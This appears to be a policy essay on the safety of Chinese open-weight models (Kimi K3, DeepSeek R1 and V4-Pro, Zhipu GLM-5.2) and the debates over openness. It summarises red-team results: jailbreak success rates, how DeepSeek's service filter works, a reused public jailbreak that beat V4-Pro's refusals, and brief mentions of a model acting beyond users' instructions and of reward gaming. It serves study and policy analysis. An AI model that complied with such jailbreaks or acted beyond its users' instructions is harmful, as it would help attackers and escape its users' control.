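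When the researchers asked what holds companies back from using open-source AI, the most common answer was unknown safety risks, at 37%. Another 36% thought AI wasn't open enough yet, and 23% worried about compliance. Jia and colleagues infer that people fear uncertainty more than breaking known rules. About 61% of respondents agreed that open-source AI would become safer and safer, and 30% were neutral.

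Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started ModelScope in 2022, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), and 70% of respondents said they had joined the open-source community because they believe AI should be open. We'd expect such people to overstate the benefits of openness, so if even they are lukewarm about whether it improves safety, that is more telling than the same answer from customers of a closed developer.

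Still, developers may rate safety lower simply because it is harder to observe. They see their costs every month but rarely see the attacks they avoided. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so one respondent may have been thinking about dangerous answers and another about leaked customer records. The respondents also volunteered through one website over six days, so they aren't a representative sample of Chinese developers.

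The bigger limitation is that this was a survey of opinion. To learn whether openness makes models safer, the researchers would have needed to ask which flaws people had reported, whether the developers had fixed them and how many users had installed the new version. A larger survey of opinion wouldn't help much. ModelScope's 2026 report, which the World Internet Conference published in April, drew on more than 10,000 responses and in-depth studies of AI creative teams. It called open-source communities the premier arena for safety governance, but even if much of the governance happens there, it may not work well.

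### The action agenda

Jia and colleagues close with five proposals for what they call responsible open-source AI. They want more research and publicity for open source, reform of its governance, more attention to its safety risks, wider use of AI across industries, and institutions that reward cooperation. On governance, they say that recognising the importance of open source doesn't mean letting it develop without order, and they admit it is still very uncertain whether people can control the risks.

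The third proposal contains most of the safety programme. Jia and colleagues propose that developers make safety part of the open-source spirit and treat AI safety as a public good. They think the community should largely govern itself, and that people should learn to govern AI while using it. They also want more attention to how publishing frontier models changes the problem, and a narrower gap between those who are good at safety work and those who aren't.

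These aims are reasonable, but they would give little help to a developer deciding whether to publish a particular model. Jia and colleagues don't propose a test that a model must pass first, or a level of capability at which the developer should keep the weights private. Learning from use is also risky because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

### Kimi K3 and Moonshot's own position

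Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Kimi K3 put pressure on Alibaba before Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max.

Moonshot doesn't argue in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that publishing the weights makes AI safer. The closest it comes to a safety statement is a warning under "Limitations" about "excessive proactiveness". Moonshot trained the model for long, difficult tasks, so it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous instruction. The company advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's standing instructions. This helps honest users but doesn't address misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Kimi K3* that the post contains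 almost nothing about risks or mitigations. Moonshot had promised more details of its evaluations in a technical report, which it published with the weights.

The Kimi K3 licence is much more specific about commercial use than about misuse. A company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using Kimi K3 commercially. A product with over 100 million monthly users has to display the model's name. On misuse, the licence only requires users to obey applicable laws. The model card doesn't explain what data the model was trained on, and NVIDIA, which also offers Kimi K3, lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed.

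Moonshot had a good commercial reason to publish Kimi K3's weights. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the magazine that open weights let other companies serve the model on machines they have already bought. Moonshot did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Kimi K3 is an example of Chinese openness, but Moonshot is not among the companies that have made a detailed safety case for openness.

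On 10 August, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy released a podcast episode, *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), in which Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, spoke with Chen Tianhao, a public policy scholar, and Li Xiaojian, who runs the company Fangcun Leap. In the introduction, the producers ask how far open models can count as global public goods and what new security risks will emerge as models become more powerful and act as agents, but they leave both questions open.

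In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. Weights fit the first part well, since copying a file doesn't use it up. They fit the second part less well in practice, because Tsinghua CISS's example needs expensive hardware (Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips) and its licence restricts large hosting companies. To the extent that open weights are a public good, attackers can't be stopped from using them either, so the term doesn't settle whether open weights do more good than harm. Jia and colleagues use "public good" to mean safety itself, which a dangerous open model could reduce.

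The podcast also covered third-party evaluation. After a discussion of 60 system cards, the documents in which developers describe their models and tests, the producers' outline links the value of such evaluation to a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks". These are presumably benchmarks whose questions the testers keep secret, which prevents developers from training on the questions but also keeps outsiders from checking whether the test is any good. Open weights don't solve this, because someone with the model still needs a good test to run on it.

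Outsiders can evaluate a model before its weights are public, as they did with Kimi K3. On 23 July, four days before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule.

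The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests that UK AISI and CAISI could run, so having the weights would probably have helped. But few other organisations have comparable staff or expertise, and those that do may not use them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* acknowledges that customers can inspect open models and run them locally, but notes that Microsoft's documentation leaves customers to evaluate the safety of models Microsoft doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones.

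Smaller groups can fill some of the gap. In August 2026, Anzen Research audited Kimi K3, partly using the released weights. The auditors recorded misaligned behaviour in 4% of test episodes with a hosting provider's filter on and the model's reasoning enabled, and in 22–26% in a less filtered set-up with reasoning turned off. Filtering and reasoning changed together, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the filter. The auditors also used other AI models as judges. Still, someone who had tested only the filtered version could have concluded that Kimi K3 behaves much better than it does, which is a good argument for letting outsiders test the weights.

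## DeepSeek: outside testing and the company's own warning about misuse

When Anzen Research audited Kimi K3, the model behaved worse in the less filtered set-up. DeepSeek had already measured a similar and much larger gap in its own R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025. That September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described in Nature how the company had trained the model. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

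In a short ethics statement, Guo and colleagues concede that attackers can get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more practical. They add that fine-tuning a public model can undo its protections. The full safety report is in the paper's supplement and in a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### The safety report on R1

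DeepSeek tested R1 both as the bare model, which is what people download, and with the external controls that DeepSeek runs on its own service. Under these controls, a program checks each query against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven safety rules. V3 checks whether the reply breaks any of the rules, and the service can then withdraw the reply. The rules cover topics such as weapons, self-harm and private data, and one requires replies to comply with local policies and laws.

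For comparison, DeepSeek used its own V3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results for other companies' models reflect any filters those companies apply, so R1 with controls is the fairer match for Claude as a service. The results for R1 without controls reflect what someone gets by downloading the model.

On six public safety benchmarks, R1 with controls averaged 95 out of 100, about level with Claude. Without controls it averaged 86, the lowest score in the comparison. The whole difference came from one benchmark, HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3 with controls and 35.0 without. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as one where R1 supplied the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. But copyright is only one of four areas that HarmBench covers, and R1 without controls failed 65% of the test,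 so copyright probably doesn't explain the whole result. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning and scored only the answers, the score without controls rose to 58.0. Much of the unsafe material was apparently in the reasoning, which anyone running the model can read.

DeepSeek's staff also wrote their own test, with 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, from religious discrimination to cybercrime. They translated the questions into English, for 1,120 in all. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or refused, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks, which are designed to get a model past its safeguards. The table shows the results as percentages of all answers.

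| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, under attack | Refused, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, bare | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with controls | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, bare | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with controls | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

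Without the controls, R1 gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the plain questions and to 85.9% of the jailbreak attempts. No other model had a jailbreak rate close to that. The controls reduced R1's rate to 4.3%, mostly through refusals. Refusing is a sensible response to a jailbreak, but the controls also raised R1's refusals of plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%, and DeepSeek prefers a careful answer to a refusal.

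DeepSeek concludes that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no external controls. This is true, but openness can't explain why R1 did so badly. Qwen2.5 is also open, and it gave unsafe answers about as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek's V3 is open too and was built from the same base model as R1, but without external controls it failed less than half as often as R1.

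R1's extra training in reasoning is a more likely cause. DeepSeek did train R1 for safety, using a reward model built from 106,000 prompts whose answers were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". But it used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because a model trained on them for longer may learn to game them.

Guo and colleagues describe R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable with GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, and it fits a further test in 50 languages, where bare R1 scored 74.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 75.2. Under attack, though, bare R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

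We can also learn little about marginal risk from the percentages, because an unsafe answer counts the same whether or not it contains new information. The ethics statement names fine-tuning as a danger, but none of the report's tests measures how fine-tuning affects R1's safeguards. A critic of the Nature paper, who introduces the published critique in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, calls the safety evaluations limited and objects to how little DeepSeek disclosed about the training data.

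DeepSeek compared R1 with a Claude model that came out in February 2025 and copied several benchmark scores from a public leaderboard in April, so it ran at least part of this evaluation after releasing the weights. Nature published the report eight months after the release. Anyone who downloaded R1 in its first weeks, when interest was highest, did so without these results.

### What DeepSeek's advice achieves

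In the safety report, DeepSeek writes that open-source sharing spreads advanced technology but "also introduces potential risks of misuse". It advises developers who build services on open models to add risk controls comparable to its own. The report includes the instructions DeepSeek gives V3 so that others can copy or adapt them.

This is good advice for an honest deployer. DeepSeek's figures suggest that if a travel company ran R1 without risk controls behind its customer chatbot, a hostile customer with a stock of jailbreaks could get an unsafe answer most of the time, and that controls as good as DeepSeek's would prevent nearly all of those answers. Some honest companies will still skip the controls, which require running a second model of 671 billion parameters, at least for flagged conversations, and accepting more refusals. Nothing obliges them to add the controls. DeepSeek has released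 its models since R1 under the MIT licence, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes, and that licence doesn't require any safeguards.

The advice to install a filter doesn't prevent misuse when the deployer intends harm, because someone who downloaded R1 to get help with a bomb would have no reason to block his own requests.

The last two rows of the table roughly show what an attacker gains from having the weights. If he could use R1 only through DeepSeek's controlled service, about 4% of his attacks would get an unsafe answer. With the weights, about 86% would, before any fine-tuning. His real gain is smaller, because he could also have used GPT-4o or Qwen2.5, which gave unsafe answers to about 30% of attacks. Even so, DeepSeek's own figures don't support the argument that deployers can restore the safeguards missing from the download, except for deployers who want to restore them.

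### Four steps from access to repair

Outside scrutiny makes a model safer only if outsiders can get access to it, they find a flaw, the developer corrects it, and users adopt the correction. DeepSeek is a good test of the claim that this happens because outsiders have examined several generations of its models. They easily got access and found flaws, but there is much less evidence that the flaws were fixed.

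Outside researchers were able to test DeepSeek's models quickly. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with a new OpenAI model in the month of R1's release. By March another team, in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), had written 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English based on China's own security requirements for generative AI services. The team had also run a further set of attacks and tested DeepSeek's image models. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for the Nature paper, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* calls this a rarity for an AI company.

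Not all of this depended on open weights. The January researchers included o3-mini, whose weights OpenAI keeps closed, in the same comparison. Access to the developer's service is often enough for a test that consists of asking questions and grading answers.

Outside testers found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, many of them excessively detailed. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reported that R1 answered a substantial share of harmful requests, and found some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. DeepSeek's own figures were later consistent with this. Outsiders therefore identified R1's most important safety problem about five months before DeepSeek's results appeared in Nature, as the outside-scrutiny claim predicts. They also found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on other companies' open models, so a weakness in one model can affect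 others.

Outside testers kept finding the same kind of weakness in later DeepSeek releases. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that the May 2025 update of R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% of plain requests and 39.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 5.8% and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The samples were small, with 120 plain requests and 96 jailbreaks. In February 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reported that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed 11.67% of the time without attacks and 45.33% with them. We can't read a trend from these numbers, because each team wrote its own questions and chose its own attacks.

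In response to referees' comments, DeepSeek revised its paper on R1, though not the model itself. It toned down its human-like descriptions of R1 and clarified technical details, including what kinds of data it had trained the model on and how safe the model was, Scientific American reports. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told the magazine that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks without a norm of publicly sharing much of this process.

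That is a real gain in disclosure from a company that did badly on risks in the 2025 transparency index. The day after publication, Nature's editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025) invited other developers to follow. Fang Liang, of China's AI Industry Alliance, thinks more Chinese companies may do so, as long as they want to publish in leading journals. But referees could ask the same questions about a closed model.

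The best evidence on correction of the model itself comes from tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more recent open model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for the research organisation FAR.AI and published the results in *Security Stress Test* on 11 May 2026. They asked it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused every plain request, but with jailbreaks it complied 98–100% of the time in every area. None of the three jailbreak methods needed expertise in machine learning, and the slowest took about two and a half hours to prepare. The jailbroken model stayed nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers to forbidden requests could be useful.

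One of the three methods was public before DeepSeek released V4-Pro. Somebody had shared it on social media as a way past the safeguards of the earlier V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without any changes. Struppek and colleagues record no response from DeepSeek and don't say whether they contacted the company before they published. FAR.AI generally tells developers about flaws they can patch and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones more widely. DeepSeek could have learned of this flaw from social media without a private report.

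V4-Pro's perfect record on plain requests suggests that DeepSeek had worked on refusals, since its earlier models failed a fair number of such requests in other tests. Refusals help against careless or impulsive misuse. Perhaps DeepSeek didn't think it worth hardening the model further, because an attacker with the weights can train the refusals away. If so, releasing the weights weakens the developer's incentive to make the corrections that are supposed to justify releasing them.

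But this explanation is incomplete, because Struppek and colleagues ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's official API. DeepSeek could have blocked a known jailbreak there, whatever people did with downloaded copies. In 2025, the company reported that external controls on its service cut R1's unsafe answers under attack to 4.3%. Either those controls didn't cover V4-Pro's API customers, or they failed against these attacks. So the contrast between a safe service and an unsafe download, which looked clear for R1, may not hold for V4-Pro.

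Even if DeepSeek corrected the flaw in its next model, some users would not switch to it. Struppek and colleagues point out that a single, unchanging piece of text will keep working indefinitely against copies of V4-Pro already in use.

Models derived from an open model are even harder to correct. Along with R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It did not put them through reinforcement learning, the stage in which it had used safety rewards to train R1, and its safety tables include no results for any of the six. A correction to R1 would not change these models or anything that other people have built on them.

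The follow-up that DeepSeek promised in its December 2026 risk policy is more like a repair process. If a later model resists the jailbreaks published for its predecessor, that will be some evidence that the process works.

### Framework 2.0 on open release

In the same week as the Nature paper, a technical standards body associated with China's internet regulator issued version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It warned that open-sourcing can pass a model's flaws on to applications built with it. Releasing foundation models openly "will widen their impact and complicate repairs" and make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", according to tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025), which retells a South China Morning Post report.

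The warning fits DeepSeek's case closely. R1's six smaller descendants illustrate how a flaw can spread, V4-Pro illustrates how hard repair is, and the "malicious models" are what Guo and colleagues meant when they wrote that fine-tuning can undo a public model's protections. Americans who worry about Chinese open weights often have a commercial or political interest in restricting them, and Chinese developers can dismiss their arguments for that reason. They can't dismiss this warning the same way, because it came from a Chinese standards body in a country whose policymakers want open models to succeed.

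The framework conflicts with the outside-scrutiny claim, which depends on corrections reaching users. But it doesn't contradict every claim for openness, since many people can benefit from studying a model even when a flaw in it spreads widely and is hard to repair.

The Chinese government hasn't concluded that companies should stop releasing weights. In September 2025, policymakers were stressing a balance between development and safety. The commerce ministry's 2026 draft export rule would allow the kind of release whose flaws the standards body considers hardest to fix.

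### Liang Wenfeng's reasons for openness

DeepSeek publishes its weights and warns about the consequences. In the safety report, it weighs the spread of technology against the risk of misuse, so there it presents openness only as a risk to safety, not as a way to make AI safer.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, seems to have explained his reasons at greater length to investors in May 2026. A leaked transcript of the four-hour meeting was circulating online by late July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, so the views below are Liang's only if the transcript is accurate. ChinaTalk reports that the leak made Liang so furious that he paused a funding round, which suggests that the meeting took place but doesn't show that the transcript's wording is accurate.

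Liang's first reason in the transcript is the company's vision. He says DeepSeek began out of goodwill towards the world and a wish to make something useful, that this vision requires openness, and that he couldn't hold his team together without it. He contrasts DeepSeek with another company, whose name is withheld in the transcript, that publishes models as if forced to.

His other reasons are restraint and a belief that nobody can keep AI's gains to themselves. The argument runs roughly like this:

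1. AI may come to account for a tenth or more of the economy, which is too much for one company to keep.
2. A company that aims for a large share will lose to a rival that offers the same thing and is content with a smaller one.
3. Publishing weights is a way of limiting one's own share.
4. So openness makes DeepSeek more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Liang thinks AGI requires a model that can keep learning the way a new employee does, and he expects such a model to eventually develop its own successor.

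Openness limits DeepSeek's share by limiting what it can charge. Anyone can host its models, so if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, another host could undercut it. Liang thinks he loses little from this, because DeepSeek runs its models efficiently enough to earn back the price of its machines in ten months at rates other hosts can't match. He also sees no clear benefit in keeping models closed, and expects that DeepSeek's strongest model will probably be open too.

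Step 2 is doubtful, since many companies with high profit margins have kept their markets for decades. But even if every step is right, the conclusion is about DeepSeek's chances of success, not safety. Liang's belief that nobody can keep AI's gains alone is a prediction about profits, while the similar-sounding dispersed-power claim is about a small group abusing its control or cutting others off. Someone who thinks AGI is dangerous could accept Liang's whole argument and count it against openness, because it implies that openness brings AGI sooner.

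ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting, and that Liang seemed to assume AGI would be open. We shouldn't read too much into the omission, because the investors asked mostly about chips, products and profits, and a founder raising money has little reason to bring up catastrophe unprompted. Liang must also have known about the risk of misuse, because he was the corresponding author of the Nature paper that warned about it. Still, he had an obvious chance to say that openness makes AI safer when he listed his reasons for it, and he doesn't say so in the transcript.

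DeepSeek made a safety argument in its December 2026 policy. The company's history best supports the part about outsiders inspecting a model's behaviour. Under the policy, DeepSeek reviews its strongest models more strictly before publishing their weights, a condition Liang didn't mention to investors in May.

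## Zhipu's case against control of frontier AI by a few

If the leaked transcript is accurate, Liang thinks that no company can keep AI's gains for itself. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, instead argues that frontier AI is more secure in many hands than in a few. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. A day later, Tang announced a new open model, GLM-5.2, and presented it as the answer to the ban.

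### From the American order to Tang's memo

The US order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which it had designed for cybersecurity professionals. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

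The letter didn't explain what the danger was. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had apparently heard of a way to jailbreak Fable that amounted to asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and saw only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with clear rules and technical evidence.

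Tang replied in a post on X late on 13 June. In its heading, he declared GLM-5.2 fully open and said that frontier intelligence belongs to everyone. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open*, Tang regretted the sudden restriction of "certain frontier models", without naming Anthropic, and wrote that science should be global. He argued that a few people shouldn't be able to monopolise frontier intelligence and revoke it at any moment, and said Zhipu would respond to blockades with "radical openness". He set the launch for 5:21, the time at which Anthropic had received its order.

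At 5:21 Zhipu gave subscribers to its coding plan access to GLM-5.2 through its own hosted service. It did not publish the weights until 16 June, so for the first few days users of GLM-5.2 depended on Zhipu much as users of Fable had depended on Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Zhipu's shares, which trade in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, still rose by more than 30% on Monday 15 June.

Washington lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place. In early July, Mythos was still available only to some American organisations that the government trusted.

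Tang returned to the subject in an internal memo on 11 July. Real safety, he wrote, comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, and not from technological barriers, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. Much of the memo concerns Zhipu's research. Tang announced a "Touch High" plan that puts artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term sales, and told his staff that anything short of the summit would be failure. The Standard lists four priorities:

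- AI that can manage large, complex engineering projects
- agents that debate, collaborate and review one another's code as "digital employees"
- models that train themselves by playing against other AIs
- "ultimate security governance", meaning safety constraints that get stronger as the models become more capable

TechNode also reports that Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability as a major direction for safety research. Researchers in this field try to learn what the parts of a network do and how they produce its answers. This part of the safety plan fits best with openness, because outsiders need the weights to do most of this work.

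The constraints fit less well with open weights. Since people can train the safeguards out of downloaded weights, constraints that grow with capability would mainly protect people who use Zhipu's service or choose to keep the constraints in place. Oversight has a similar problem, because people who see an open model do something alarming can't switch off the copies. This would be especially bad if the model could train itself.

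### Three things the dispersed-power claim can mean

Tang moves from the American order to a conclusion about safety, roughly like this:

1. In June, a letter from one government took two frontier models away from all their users within about a day.
2. A government or company that can do this once can do it again, for bad reasons as well as good ones.
3. Nobody can do it to a model that people have already downloaded.
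4. So people who hold the weights don't depend on the judgment or goodwill of a few.
5. AI is safer when fewer people depend on a few in this way.

The first four steps are about right, at least for people who can run the model themselves. Step 5 is harder to assess because "safer" could mean that nobody can revoke people's access, that those who control AI find it harder to abuse their power, or that a catastrophe is less likely. The June episode is good evidence only for the first of these.

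Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. All of them lost access, including Americans, who weren't the order's target. Anyone running an open model on their own machines would have been unaffected. Losing access matters for safety when the users are defenders. A hundred cybersecurity experts signed an open letter arguing that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers, who would get capable models regardless, and Hugging Face's defenders turned to GLM-5.2 while dealing with a breach that summer. Most people who lost Fable were probably only inconvenienced, though, and they got it back in less than four weeks.

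The evidence about abuse is weaker. People who worry about concentrated power usually have in mind a government or company that uses AI to spy on people, censor them or attack its rivals. In June, the US government denied people a tool and gave vague reasons. That was arbitrary, if Anthropic's account is right, but it doesn't show whether open weights would restrain anything worse. Open weights don't seem to have restrained the order, since the controls on Fable were reportedly lifted because of the new safeguards, not because GLM-5.2 had arrived.

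China fits poorly with the idea that open weights check abuse. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in Tech Policy Press that Chinese officials probably don't expect open models to help dissidents much. Reaching large numbers of people online in China means passing several layers of identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI, and developers build some political restrictions into the weights before release. If Webster is right, the government that has seen the most open releases at home doesn't feel constrained by them. Open models may do more in countries where people can already organise freely, but much of the effect would then come from that freedom.

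The episode counts slightly against Tang on catastrophe. Suppose the officials had been right that the jailbreak let people attack hospitals. Anthropic removed the model from every customer in about a day and could bring it back with better safeguards. If someone found an equally serious jailbreak for GLM-5.2, no government letter could get the model withdrawn from every user, because the downloaded copies that secure people's access to open weights also make a dangerous release permanent.

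Tang could answer that the worst catastrophe would be one government or company using AI to seize lasting control over everyone else. That is a serious possibility, and a world with one holder of frontier AI would be much more exposed to it than a world with several. But several governments or companies could hold frontier AI without everyone having it. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials worried that Washington might use Mythos against China, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that China needs its own Mythos. A Chinese Mythos could counterbalance the American one even if its developer never published the weights.

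### Who can run the model

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. This saves computation, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory. Even at one byte per parameter, they take up about 750 gigabytes, and an ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

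When Zhipu publishes weights, much of the power it gives up may pass to a fairly small number of cloud companies, governments and large firms. A small business that uses GLM-5.2 through a cloud company still depends on that company, which can cut off its access.

That business is better off, though, because it can change suppliers. No other company could offer Fable after Anthropic withdrew it, but if one host drops GLM-5.2, another can keep offering the same model, and anyone with enough machines can become a host. There is plenty of demand for this, as Fortune reports that by mid-June Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a popular platform that gives customers access to many different models. A government can still order every host on its territory to stop, so the protection depends on having hosts in several countries that customers can legally use.

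Smaller versions help too. People can store each parameter with less precision. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would shrink to about 380 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Or a developer can train a much smaller model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. A model like that may be enough for a clinic that wants to keep summarising patient notes whatever the US government does. It would be much less useful to people hoping to stand up to a government with the best model and a hundred thousand chips to run it on.

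Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to train frontier models, and use them through partners abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The US government can therefore delay GLM-5.2's successors, even though it can't take back GLM-5.2 itself. Publishing weights may reduce the dependence on Nvidia over time. The Jamestown Foundation observes that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware directly to a model whose weights are public, though it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

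### The power to harm

People who distrust concentrated power usually want to spread it out, which works quite well in politics. If a thousand people each have a small share of power and one turns out to be a tyrant, the others can stop him, but only because the harm each person can do is roughly limited by his share.

Wide access may not be safer for some AI abilities. For example, a model might be able to guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. If one person in a million would use it that way, five organisations holding the model would almost certainly have no such person in charge, but ten million people holding it would include about ten. The rest couldn't stop those ten by outnumbering them, and the virus might spread before anyone identified them.

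One reply is that limiting frontier models to a few holders isn't safe either, because a government can do far more damage than a criminal with the same model. On cyberattacks, Webster makes the related point that Anthropic had a skilled security team and enormous computing power as well as a new model when it showed what Mythos could find. An attacker who downloads open weights gets only the model, so the download adds less to the threat than the model's abilities suggest.

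Webster's point is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that open weights disperse power. If criminals lack the resources to bring down a power grid even with the weights, citizens presumably lack the resources to resist a government. Open weights most help people who already have skills and machines, whatever their aims. Webster's point is also about hacking, and biological attacks might require fewer resources.

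A compromise would be to give vetted users in many countries access to the most dangerous models and to publish the rest. This would make a monopoly difficult without giving the most dangerous models to everyone. Tang would object that somebody has to do the vetting, and in early July only American organisations had access to Mythos. He would be right that the compromise offers little reassurance to a hospital in Jakarta, but the hospital is better off without access if the alternative is that anybody can have a model that can be used to cause a pandemic.

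So whether to publish a model's weights depends on what the model can do. Tang's argument is a good one for most abilities, because losing access to them is a bigger danger than a single bad user, but not for the few where the reverse is true. The slogan that frontier intelligence belongs to everyone covers both kinds of ability, but Zhipu distinguished between them when it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3.

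### Zhipu's interest in openness

Zhipu makes money from the policy that Tang recommends. Its shares rose more than 800% between their January debut and mid-June, and its models have spread abroad largely because they are free to download. It also sells subscriptions to the same models, and it gains customers when closed American models look unreliable.

This explains why Tang makes the argument so often and loudly, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Anthropic gains if governments restrict open weights, and The Next Web notes that nearly everyone in the debate stands to benefit from the position they take.

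The motive does matter for predicting what Zhipu will do. People keep the weights they have already downloaded, but they can keep up with the frontier only if someone keeps publishing new ones. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, points out that training costs rise as models get bigger, so Chinese companies will be increasingly tempted to close their best models and charge for them. Alibaba has already done this with Qwen4-Max. Tang's plan to put research ahead of short-term sales might make Zhipu more patient, but the company still has to fund that research.

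### Beijing considers limits of its own

Tang's June post was about a decision in Washington, but by the time he wrote the memo, he also had to worry about one in Beijing. On 7 July, four days before the memo, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to The Straits Times, the commerce ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended. Two of the three anonymous sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. Officials hadn't settled the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models or never take effect.

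The same report describes a proposal Chinese legal experts discussed in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) presents the July talks as an attempt to get the kind of control over access that Washington already had.

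Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing. Some people took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and security, because Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Schaefer reads the speech similarly. She thinks China isn't ready to give up open source, partly because foreign users may come to depend on Chinese technology, but she expects more tests before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

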